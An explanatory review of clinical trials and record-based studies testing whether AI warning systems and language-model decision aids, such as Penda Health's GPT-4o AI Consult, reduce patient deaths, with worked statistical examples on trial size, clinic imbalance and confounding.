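The MARS-ED trial, at an emergency department in Maastricht, the Netherlands, tested RISKINDEX, a model that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the model's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' impressions. The investigators randomized 1,303 patients, and 45 died in each group.

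Doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. They changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients in the model-guided group, even though the score was higher than they had expected in about a quarter of cases. Care was practically the same in both groups, so it is not surprising that similar numbers of patients died. The trial was also far too small to measure an effect on survival. At this death rate, detecting a 15% reduction in deaths would take about 8,700 patients per group. The investigators planned the trial as a pilot, and Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, lists deaths as a secondary outcome. MARS-ED does show that a better prediction may change nothing if it arrives after the doctor has decided what to do.

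The weak-heart alert came from the same Taiwanese group as the mortality alert. It screens for a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) used record numbers to randomize 13,631 hospital patients who were not under a cardiologist's care.

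Doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% of those in the group without it. They did not order more heart scans overall, but in flagged patients a larger share of the scans found a low ejection fraction (34% against 20%). Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% of those in the other group had died, and the hazard ratio for death was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17).

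The alert could hardly have changed that death rate. It led to about four extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, or 27 in the alert group. If one in ten of those patients would have died within a month without treatment, and treatment saved half of those who would have died, the alert would have saved one or two lives in a group with nearly 300 deaths. Treatment for a weak heart also takes longer than 30 days to produce most of its benefit.

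Tsai and colleagues changed the trial a good deal after registering it. The registry entry originally specified 84,000 patients at several centres, a lower ejection fraction and 90 days of follow-up. They updated the entry in October 2024, 17 months after the last patient's ECG. This casts more doubt on the results for extra diagnoses, the new primary outcome, than on those for deaths.

Like trials of AI warning systems, TRIAGE III tested whether fewer patients die when doctors are told who is likely to die, but it used a blood marker instead of an AI model. Schultz, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Use of the prognostic biomarker suPAR in the emergency department*, studied suPAR, a protein whose level rises with inflammation. Two Danish emergency departments switched routine suPAR testing on and off every three weeks. The marker predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.83, better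 than age or the other blood tests in the study.

After about a year, 13.9% of the patients from the testing periods had died, compared with 14.3% of the others (hazard ratio 0.97, interval 0.89 to 1.07). This trial is the most informative of the four because it recorded 2,367 deaths among 16,801 patients. Its results make a reduction in the death rate of more than about 11% unlikely.

Doctors received lectures, pocket cards showing the death rate at each level of the marker, and advice to look for hidden disease when a high result had no obvious cause. Of the 85 who answered a survey, nearly nine in ten said they had noticed the results. Yet 1.3% of patients went to intensive care both with and without testing, and doctors diagnosed no more new cancers with it. When testing was on, 10.3% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 8.7% when it was off.

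### Sepsis alerts

Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and delay is dangerous, so an alert for it should have a better chance of saving lives. The largest randomized trial, SCREEN, used a simple rule instead of a trained model. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Five Saudi hospitals switched it on ward by ward in a stepped wedge design. According to NEJM Journal Watch, staff were trained in how to respond, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge each alert and document what they did.

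Critical Care Reviews reports that, across 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjusting for differences between wards and periods, the investigators estimated that the alert had reduced deaths by 15% (interval 7% to 23%). Both results can be true only if patients admitted while the alert was on were already about 19% more likely to die. They may have been, because the alert periods came later in the pandemic and 11.8% of those patients had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The estimated benefit therefore depends entirely on how well the statistical model corrected for the pandemic.

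Staff did respond, and 14.4% of patients got intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert, compared with 6.8% when the alert was hidden. There were also signs of harm, even after adjustment, with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis and more gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on.

A smaller American trial, run by Tarabichi and colleagues and described by Taj and colleagues, did use machine learning. It randomized 598 emergency patients with sepsis and paired the model's warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. With the warning, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The second outcome combines survival with time in hospital, so it doesn't show how many lives the warning saved.

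The best precedent for a simple display is a trial in newborns. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) describes the trial, which included 3,003 very small premature babies in nine intensive care units. Software calculated a score from each baby's heart rhythm, which often changes in the hours before doctors diagnose sepsis, and staff could see the score for only half of the babies, chosen at random. *HeRO monitoring to reduce mortality in NICU patients* (Fairchild and Aschner, 2012) reports that mortality was more than 20% lower among the babies whose scores staff could see. Some of the same researchers later tested CoMET in adults, hoping for a similar result.

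### Why the results differ

| Trial | Patients or stays | Response to the warning | Deaths with and without it | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese mortality alert | 15,965 | Doctor decides | 3.6% and 4.3% (90 days) | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| CONCERN | 60,893 | Staff decide | 0.55% and 0.95% (in hospital, as first event) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Newborn heart-rate score | 3,003 | Display of the score | More than 20% lower | |
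| SCREEN | 60,055 | Structured assessment | 3.2% and 3.1% (in hospital, 90 days) | 0.85 (0.77–0.93), adjusted |
| Cardiac-ward display | 10,422 | Suggested check | No difference in event-free hours | |
| MARS-ED | 1,303 | Doctor decides | 7.0% and 6.8% (31 days) | 1.02 (0.69–1.52) |
| Weak-heart alert | 13,631 | Doctor decides | 4.3% and 4.5% (30 days) | 1.00 (0.84–1.17) |
| TRIAGE III | 16,801 | Advice | 13.9% and 14.3% (about a year) | 0.97 (0.89–1.07) |

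The trials in the table don't support the common explanation that an alert works only if staff have to do something specific in response. In the trials of CONCERN and the Taiwanese mortality alert, staff decided how to respond, and both trials reported fewer deaths. SCREEN had the most structured response, and its benefit appears only after adjustment. A required response may still help, but none of these trials compared the same alert with and without one.

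The results fit better with what staff did. Intensive care increased in the Taiwanese trial and in CONCERN, while care hardly changed in MARS-ED and TRIAGE III. But the weak-heart alert sent more flagged patients to a cardiologist without changing the number of deaths. Conversely, in ReachMD's *PRONTO Trial* (2026), adding a rapid blood test to a standard warning score did not produce the expected change in early antibiotic use, yet fewer patients died within 28 days.

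Another possible explanation is that some risks are easier to treat than others. A premature baby with sepsis needs antibiotics at once, so a warning a few hours earlier could easily matter. A high suPAR level might come from cancer, smoking, heart disease or old age, and an emergency doctor can do little about most of those. The Taiwanese mortality alert doesn't fit this explanation well, because its warning was just as unspecific. If its benefit is real, simply drawing a doctor's attention to a patient can help.

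Differences in ordinary care probably matter less than one might expect. The two Taiwanese alerts came from the same research group and hospital system, but only one appeared to save lives. Still, an alert should do more good where staff miss more, which may have helped CONCERN during the pandemic and held back the cardiac-ward display, since many patients there were already on continuous heart monitors.

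Chance could account for more of the split than any of these explanations. Every interval in the table except CONCERN's includes a true reduction of 10%. Pooling the Taiwanese mortality alert, the weak-heart alert, MARS-ED and the 30-day deaths in TRIAGE III gives a ratio of about 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.03. If all four warnings had the same effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. With CONCERN included, that falls to less than 1%. The four tools are too different for 0.94 to describe any one of them, but the calculation shows that the figures don't justify concluding that two alerts worked and the others failed. CONCERN is the only outlier, and it also counted deaths in the most unusual way.

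Meta-analyses of more studies may look more favourable. *Management and Prediction of Acute Pancreatitis Severity Using AI* cites one by Yuan and colleagues in which AI warnings reduced deaths in hospital and within 30 days. The pooled studies differed in their patients, models and definitions of the outcome, so the average is as hard to apply to a particular alert as the 0.94 above.

Selective publication would make warning systems look more effective than they are. Four of the trials in the table reported no benefit, so some failures do get published, but they may take longer to appear. The cardiac-ward trial was due to finish enrolling patients in late 2022 and was published in a journal in February 2026, while CONCERN finished in October 2022 and its results were public by June 2024. One pair of trials is weak evidence of a delay, and there are too few trials for the usual statistical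 checks for missing studies to help much.

In October 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues published *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a randomized trial of ward alerts in several South Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company. The trial uses a stepped wedge design, so its result, like SCREEN's, will depend on how well they adjust for changes over time.

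## What trials of language models have found

Investigators do not yet appear to have published a language-model trial designed to detect a difference in deaths, and most language-model trials have measured something other than health. The main randomized trial of a language model with a patient outcome, the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, recorded six deaths, while several trials of warning systems recorded hundreds. The only language-model study in the review by Taj and colleagues used written cases.

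### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial at Penda Health's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi from April to July 2025. They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to see GPT-4o's green, yellow or red comments in the patient's record and 51 to work without them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, most of them with a fever or an infection. It excluded the patients most likely to die, those who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral.

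The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an inappropriate prescription, or death. Research assistants phoned patients to ask about problems without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then independently judged whether each reported event met the definition of treatment failure and whether it was related to the original illness, using a summary that did not reveal the patient's group. A third physician settled any disagreement they could not resolve. Because the panel judged only reported events, a wrong prescription that caused no trouble would probably not have counted.

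Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to one more). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult and the adjusted estimate was lower, but chance could explain either difference.

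### How the adjustment reversed the result

A treatment can do better in every clinic and still do worse overall if more of its patients come from clinics where failure is common. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by 20% in both clinics.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
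| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The Kenyan patients were spread across clinics at least as unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. Clinics averaged only six or seven officers, so most of a clinic's officers could easily end up in the same group by chance. Some officers also see many more patients than others.

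In eight of the 16 clinics, most of the trial's patients saw an officer with AI Consult. Those eight clinics supplied 70% of the AI group but 32% of the comparison group. For this imbalance alone to move the odds ratio from a raw 1.08 to 0.77, failure would have to be about two and a half times as common at those eight clinics as at the others. That is possible, but it would be a big difference for clinics run by the same company.

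Differences between officers may account for the rest. Suppose one officer with the tool had 20 failures among 90 patients. The raw count would include all 20, a fifth of the AI group's total, but the statistical model would attribute most of them to the officer instead of the tool. That is right if the officer would have had just as many without it.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because a patient's clinic can affect the outcome and the tool does not affect which clinic the patient attends. But a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also report that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. However, each clinic had only about 12 failures, and the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so the estimates would tend to agree even if each clinic's own data provided little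 evidence.

### What the tool changed

The expert panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had 1.71 times the odds of a better grade for the treatment plan (interval 1.25 to 2.34), and the results for diagnosis and completeness of the notes were similar. This ratio compares odds across several grades, so it does not mean that 71% more patients got the right treatment.

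Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the panel judged care by what officers wrote, and officers could copy the model's suggestions. When the investigators looked at particular decisions, they found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55), new diagnoses of high blood pressure (0.85, 0.67 to 1.08) or starting treatment for it (0.68, 0.37 to 1.23). Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs.

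The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

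Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospitalizations to the tool.

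### Fewer errors in the earlier study

Penda had tested the same version of AI Consult just before the trial. For that earlier study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to those clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians from several countries rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates in the table are calculated from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat that the study reports for its main period.

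| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These ratings have the same weakness as those in the trial, because the raters saw only the records and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and supplied several of the authors. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, according to the University of Birmingham.

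Patients in both groups reported similar results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officers had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Similar shares made an unplanned return visit to Penda, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

Most errors evidently did little harm within a week or two. The raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who answered said they felt better. Many infections clear up even when the patient takes the wrong drug or no drug.

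This limits how large an effect the later trial could have found. If every treatment failure in the trial came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of dangerous and harmless errors alike, failures would fall from 20 to 17.4 per 1,000 patients. Detecting that drop would take about 43,000 patients per group, before adding the extra patients that cluster randomization requires, and the trial had fewer than 5,000. If errors caused only half of the failures, it would take about 176,000 per group.

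Better prescribing can make patients more likely to seek care elsewhere. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Someone who expected an antibiotic and did not get one may go to a pharmacy instead. Counting further visits as failures could therefore make a tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions look worse. This probably mattered little in the Kenyan trial, where the two groups used antibiotics at similar rates.

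The study's investigators judged two deaths potentially preventable. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose officer did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running in the background and produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer did have access. The tool recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and the officer may never have seen them.

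These cases show how a language model could save a life, but they are poor evidence of how often it would. The reviewers already knew both patients had died. The first comment was red in nearly half of all visits, so a red alert did little to distinguish these two patients from thousands who recovered.

### Why patients did no better in the trial

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. If AI Consult reduced treatment failures by 23%, as the adjusted estimate suggests, investigators would have needed about 460 failures to detect it, and more after accounting for clustering, but they observed 196. But a very large effect is unlikely, because the halving they had planned for lies just outside the confidence interval.

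The patients' good prospects were the main limit on what the tool could improve, since 98% of them avoided treatment failure without it. Good care at the clinics may also have left less to improve. Agweyu and colleagues point to Penda's audits and feedback, and Penda had earlier used simpler, rule-based reminders to raise its officers' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But if the raters were right, more than half of visits involved a treatment error, so care could still have been much better.

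There is more evidence for partial uptake. In the first month of the earlier study, officers resolved few of the red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4%. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others, whose alerts were hidden. Treatment errors fell by 13% in this period, though the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. The later trial included no added incentives to use the tool.

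Visit lengths also suggest that officers engaged with the tool less in the trial. In the earlier study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and the extra time came mainly in visits with many comments. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. This evidence is weak because the two studies may have measured time differently.

Making advice available is not enough. Officers had to open an older version of the tool themselves, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose over eight months in 2024, but only from 4% to 47% of visits. Officers tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, when they could also most easily overlook something unusual. The version in the trial commented automatically, but officers still had to act on the comments.

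The comparison officers may have benefited from the tool too. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and about half of Penda's officers had just had AI Consult for up to 11 weeks. Unless the new comparison group included only officers who had never had the tool, some of them had probably used it recently. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first comment was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If they kept those habits, their patients in the comparison group also benefited, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

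A longer follow-up might have revealed benefits for chronic illnesses such as diabetes, where better treatment takes years to prevent a heart attack. But the tool would have had to change long-term treatment, and the results for high blood pressure give no sign that it did. Follow-up would also have had to last much longer than a few extra weeks, because most patients had short illnesses.

The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Wrong advice does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the panel approved of 92% of the red alerts it reviewed. But reviewing alerts cannot reveal the problems the model missed. In three cases in the earlier study, the model failed to suggest a safer course, and in one of them a woman in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug. A newer model might catch more of these problems, if it is fast enough. Penda valued speed over the better reasoning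 of slower models because it is hard for an officer to act on a comment that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

The tool's benefits and harms may also have roughly cancelled out. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from the older version. The model's advice reduced a risk in the officer's own notes in 118 records, but it contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115, and officers at least partly adopted 67 of those. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The newer version gave unsafe advice less often in the red alerts that the panel reviewed, so it seems unlikely that the harms fully cancelled out the benefits.

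Low uptake and the small number of failures seem the most convincing explanations. They reinforce each other, because advice that officers follow only in part has a smaller effect, which takes a larger trial to detect. Neither explanation shows that the benefit is real, since we would also expect these results if AI Consult improved the notes but did nothing for patients.

### Language models in hospitals

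Deaths are more common in hospitals than in walk-in clinics, but the one completed hospital trial that counted deaths was still far too small to detect an effect on them. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomized 66 emergency physicians at two hospitals in San Diego. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the records of patients with sepsis when they left hospital and checked their care against SEP-1, a federal checklist for treating severe sepsis. Physicians in the intervention group then got an email that congratulated them or explained what they had missed. Because the email came after the patient's treatment, it could help only later patients.

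Among 301 patients, care met the checklist in 82.9% of cases in the feedback group and 70.1% in the comparison group. Within 30 days, 25 of 180 patients died in the feedback group (13.9%) and 13 of 121 in the comparison group (10.7%). The odds ratio for death was 1.34 (interval 0.65 to 2.77), which is compatible with both a substantial benefit and serious harm. With a 10.7% death rate in the comparison group, detecting a 15% relative reduction would take about 5,400 patients per group.

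The improvement in checklist completion may have had little to do with treatment. Most of it came from one step, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which physicians missed for 1.7% of patients with feedback and 13.2% without. They could complete this step by giving the fluid or by writing down a good reason for giving less. Among patients who qualified for the full dose, 74.0% received it with feedback and 66.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

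Boussina and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no moderate or strong evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to better survival. Better compliance therefore does not show that fewer patients died. Hospitals still have a reason to improve compliance, because Medicare bases its payments partly on the score.

### Patients as users

Patients used the chatbot themselves in some of these trials, and the largest of those measured consultations and opinions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA asked patients about their symptoms before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The analysis included 2,069 people randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight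 to the specialist.

Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 in the PreA group and 3.44 in the comparison group. Specialists rated the report's usefulness for coordinating care at 3.69 in the PreA group and 1.73 in the comparison group, but the comparison group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have scored better.

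The investigators also compared the specialists' notes and found no detectable difference in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This eases the concern that doctors would copy the chatbot, but it also makes a large effect on health unlikely, because the chatbot has few ways to improve a patient's condition without changing the doctor's decisions. Shorter consultations might let sick patients see a doctor sooner, but waiting times were about the same for doctors in the trial and similar doctors outside it.

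Trials in chronic disease have been smaller. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, enrolled 45 people on dialysis at three South Korean hospitals. Some used a GPT-4o chatbot that took account of their own test results, some used one that did not, and the rest received standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalized version reported less unmet need for information about diet and medicines than those with the general version, but did not differ significantly from those who received standard care.

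The investigators propose a follow-up trial with 50 to 55 patients per group to study long-term clinical outcomes. A trial that size would be too small to measure an effect on survival. If 15% of dialysis patients died during the trial under standard care, the chatbot would have to cut deaths to about 1% for the trial to have 80% power. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes another early trial, which tested whether a chatbot could help teach people to manage osteoporosis.

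Blood pressure would be a more useful outcome, because if a chatbot lowered it by helping people take proven drugs, the evidence from trials of those drugs could also support the chatbot. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviews nine studies, five of which reported blood pressure. In one, patients using the programme were more likely than those under usual care to have their blood pressure under control at both six and 12 months. Three others compared groups or tested for a change over time and found no clear advantage. The fifth followed a single patient. Some of these chatbots were not language models. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* describes one of the five, TensioBot, as rule-based.

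Mental health has many studies but few trials. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT. Of these, 83% had no human participants, and only three were controlled trials.

### Trials under way

Intensive care is a sensible place to look for an effect on survival because many patients there die. A completed pilot at Seoul National University Hospital let intensive care doctors use generative AI during some work periods and not others. The pilot tested whether the approach was feasible and useful, according to *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, Tundra Space's copy of the pilot's registry entry.

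A larger trial plans to enrol 1,000 intensive care patients. ChatGPT-5 will produce advice for all of them, but doctors will see it for only some. Tundra Space's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* lists medical errors during the first week as the primary outcome and death within 90 days as a secondary one, and gives a completion date of June 2029. After each patient is discharged, reviewers who do not know which group the patient was in will determine the correct diagnosis from the records. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, another copy of the registry entry, shows that the trial had not begun recruiting by May 2026.

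The trial should show whether doctors who see the advice make fewer errors with very sick patients, who are less likely than Penda's patients to recover despite an error. It is unlikely to show whether the advice reduces deaths. With 500 patients in each group and a death rate of 25% under usual care, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 18% or lower, which is a larger relative reduction than most treatments achieve. The model will be nearly four years old when the trial finishes.

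## What can be learned without a new trial

The intensive care trial of ChatGPT-5 will not finish until 2029, but hospitals already hold records of millions of past patients. Researchers can run a model over those records and check whether more patients survived when their doctors happened to do what the model advises. The result can be badly wrong, because a record shows only what happened after the treatment the doctor chose. Researchers have to use other patients, who may have been more or less ill, to estimate how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

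### Confounding by indication

Doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so treated patients may die more often even when the treatment helps. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. In the invented example below, a drug prevents a fifth of deaths in both severe and mild illness, and a model recommends it for everyone.

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
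|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severely ill | 800 | 256 (32%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| 1,000 mildly ill | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 264 (26.4%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation died more than twice as often as the others, although the recommendations were right for both groups. Another model that recommended against the drug for everyone would look excellent on the same records, but following it would cause deaths.

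Researchers who know how ill each patient was can correct this by comparing treated and untreated patients separately among the severely ill and the mildly ill. Of the 2,000 patients, 360 (18%) would have died if all had received the drug, compared with 450 (22.5%) if none had. The correction fails if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked grey and confused but didn't record those signs.

A model can also look better than it is when its data contain traces of what doctors already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives the example of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

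### Before-and-after comparisons

One way to keep doctors' choices from biasing the results is to compare everyone treated before a hospital installed the software with everyone treated afterwards. This comparison assumes that nothing else affecting survival changed between the two periods, either in the patients or in their care.

Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023), in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, used this design at an Israeli trauma centre. Software from Aidoc checked head scans for bleeding and notified the radiologist, who had previously read scans in the order they arrived. Among patients with bleeding in the head, 27.7% died within 30 days in 2017, before the software was introduced, and 17.5% in 2019, after it was introduced. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.48 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.79).

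The researchers also followed two conditions that the software did not look for. If the whole hospital had improved, fewer of those patients should have died too. The share who died within 30 days rose from 2.4% to 3.6% for strokes caused by a blocked artery and from 7.0% to 11.0% for heart attacks, though chance could explain both rises. This is evidence against a general improvement, but it doesn't rule out a change that affected only brain haemorrhage, such as a new surgeon. The number of stroke patients also nearly doubled, from 608 to 1,126, so the hospital's intake or its way of recording diagnoses had probably changed.

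The share of haemorrhage patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots also fell, from 41.8% in 2017 to 28.8% in 2019. Bleeding is harder to stop in people on these drugs, and in 2017 these patients died more often than the others (36.5% against 22.4%). At those death rates, the change in patients would by itself lower mortality by about two percentage points. Kotovich and colleagues adjusted for this change, but they could not adjust for small bleeds that radiologists would once have missed. If the software found more of these, the extra mild cases would lower the death rate without anyone being saved.

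A more serious problem is that the 27.7% and 17.5% leave out patients who died more than 30 days after admission, although they were alive on day 30 and should count as survivors. This removed 61 of the 289 patients from 2017 but only 23 of the 298 from 2019, probably because the earlier patients had two more years in which to die. With everyone included, 63 of 289 patients (21.8%) died within 30 days in 2017 and 48 of 298 (16.1%) in 2019. The fall is then less than six percentage points instead of ten, with an unadjusted p-value of about 0.08.

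The average turnaround time for scans fell by an eighth, which could be due to chance. Such a small gain in speed seems unlikely to save even one patient in 20.

### Comparing with places that do not have the tool

Researchers can strengthen a before-and-after study by following similar patients elsewhere over the same two periods. If deaths fall from 21 to 16 per 1,000 on wards with an alert, and from 21 to 19 on wards without one, researchers credit the alert with three fewer deaths per 1,000 instead of five. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the alert, deaths would have changed by the same amount on both sets of wards.

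CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has been tested this way. *Study*, a University of Toronto news article (Miller, 2024), reports that "unanticipated mortality" fell 26% after the hospital introduced the system. The study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to specialist units that did not have the alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review.

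Those numbers are small for an outcome as rare as death. If half the admissions came in each period and 2% of patients died without the alerts, a 26% reduction would mean about 101 deaths in general medicine instead of 136. Even if deaths on the specialist units had not changed, the interval for the difference between the two sets of wards would run from about 50% fewer deaths to 10% more.

The word "unanticipated" also matters. According to the SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, the patients the study excluded included those in palliative care. As with CONCERN's exclusions, this is harmless only if staff had classified the patients as palliative before any alert.

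Kaiser Permanente, a health care company in California, produced much stronger evidence with its Advance Alert Monitor. The model estimates every hour the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. Specially trained nurses review the alerts remotely and call a rapid-response nurse on the ward, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals, a few at a time, between 2016 and 2019.

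*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compares 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert if the system had been running. The researchers calculated the second group's scores afterwards from the records, so they could select both groups by the same rule. After adjustment, 30-day mortality was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

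The rollout resembled a stepped wedge trial, but very little of its order was random. Managers put the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and emergencies first, in random order, and scheduled the other 16 by geography and convenience. The analysis therefore relies on adjusting for each hospital's usual death rate, the trend over time, and patients' age, diagnosis and severity of illness. An unrecorded factor would have to be powerful to explain the whole result. One that doubled the risk of death, for example, would have to affect half of the comparison patients and only about a quarter of the others.

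The benefit is therefore probably real, which would fit with the Taiwanese ECG trial, where the alert reduced deaths among flagged patients by 31%. But each Kaiser hospital also got round-the-clock rapid-response nurses who had no regular patients, so a hospital that bought the model without hiring the nurses could not expect the same result.

### Target trial emulation

Some comparisons of patient records go wrong because researchers didn't specify the trial they were trying to replace. In target trial emulation, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, researchers first write the protocol for the trial they would like to run, then imitate each part of it using the records.

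The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, shows why this helps. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Researchers can write down the design of a trial in which investigators randomly ignore sepsis alerts, even though no ethics committee would let them run it.

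| Part of the trial | Target trial | Imitation in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with a first sepsis alert and no antibiotics yet | The same, using only what staff knew at the time |
| Treatments | A response within three hours, or none | The same, taken from the alert log |
| Assignment | Random, at the time of the alert | Adjustment for recorded differences between patients |
| Start of follow-up | The alert | The alert, for everyone |
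| Outcome | Death from any cause within 30 days | The same, from a death registry |

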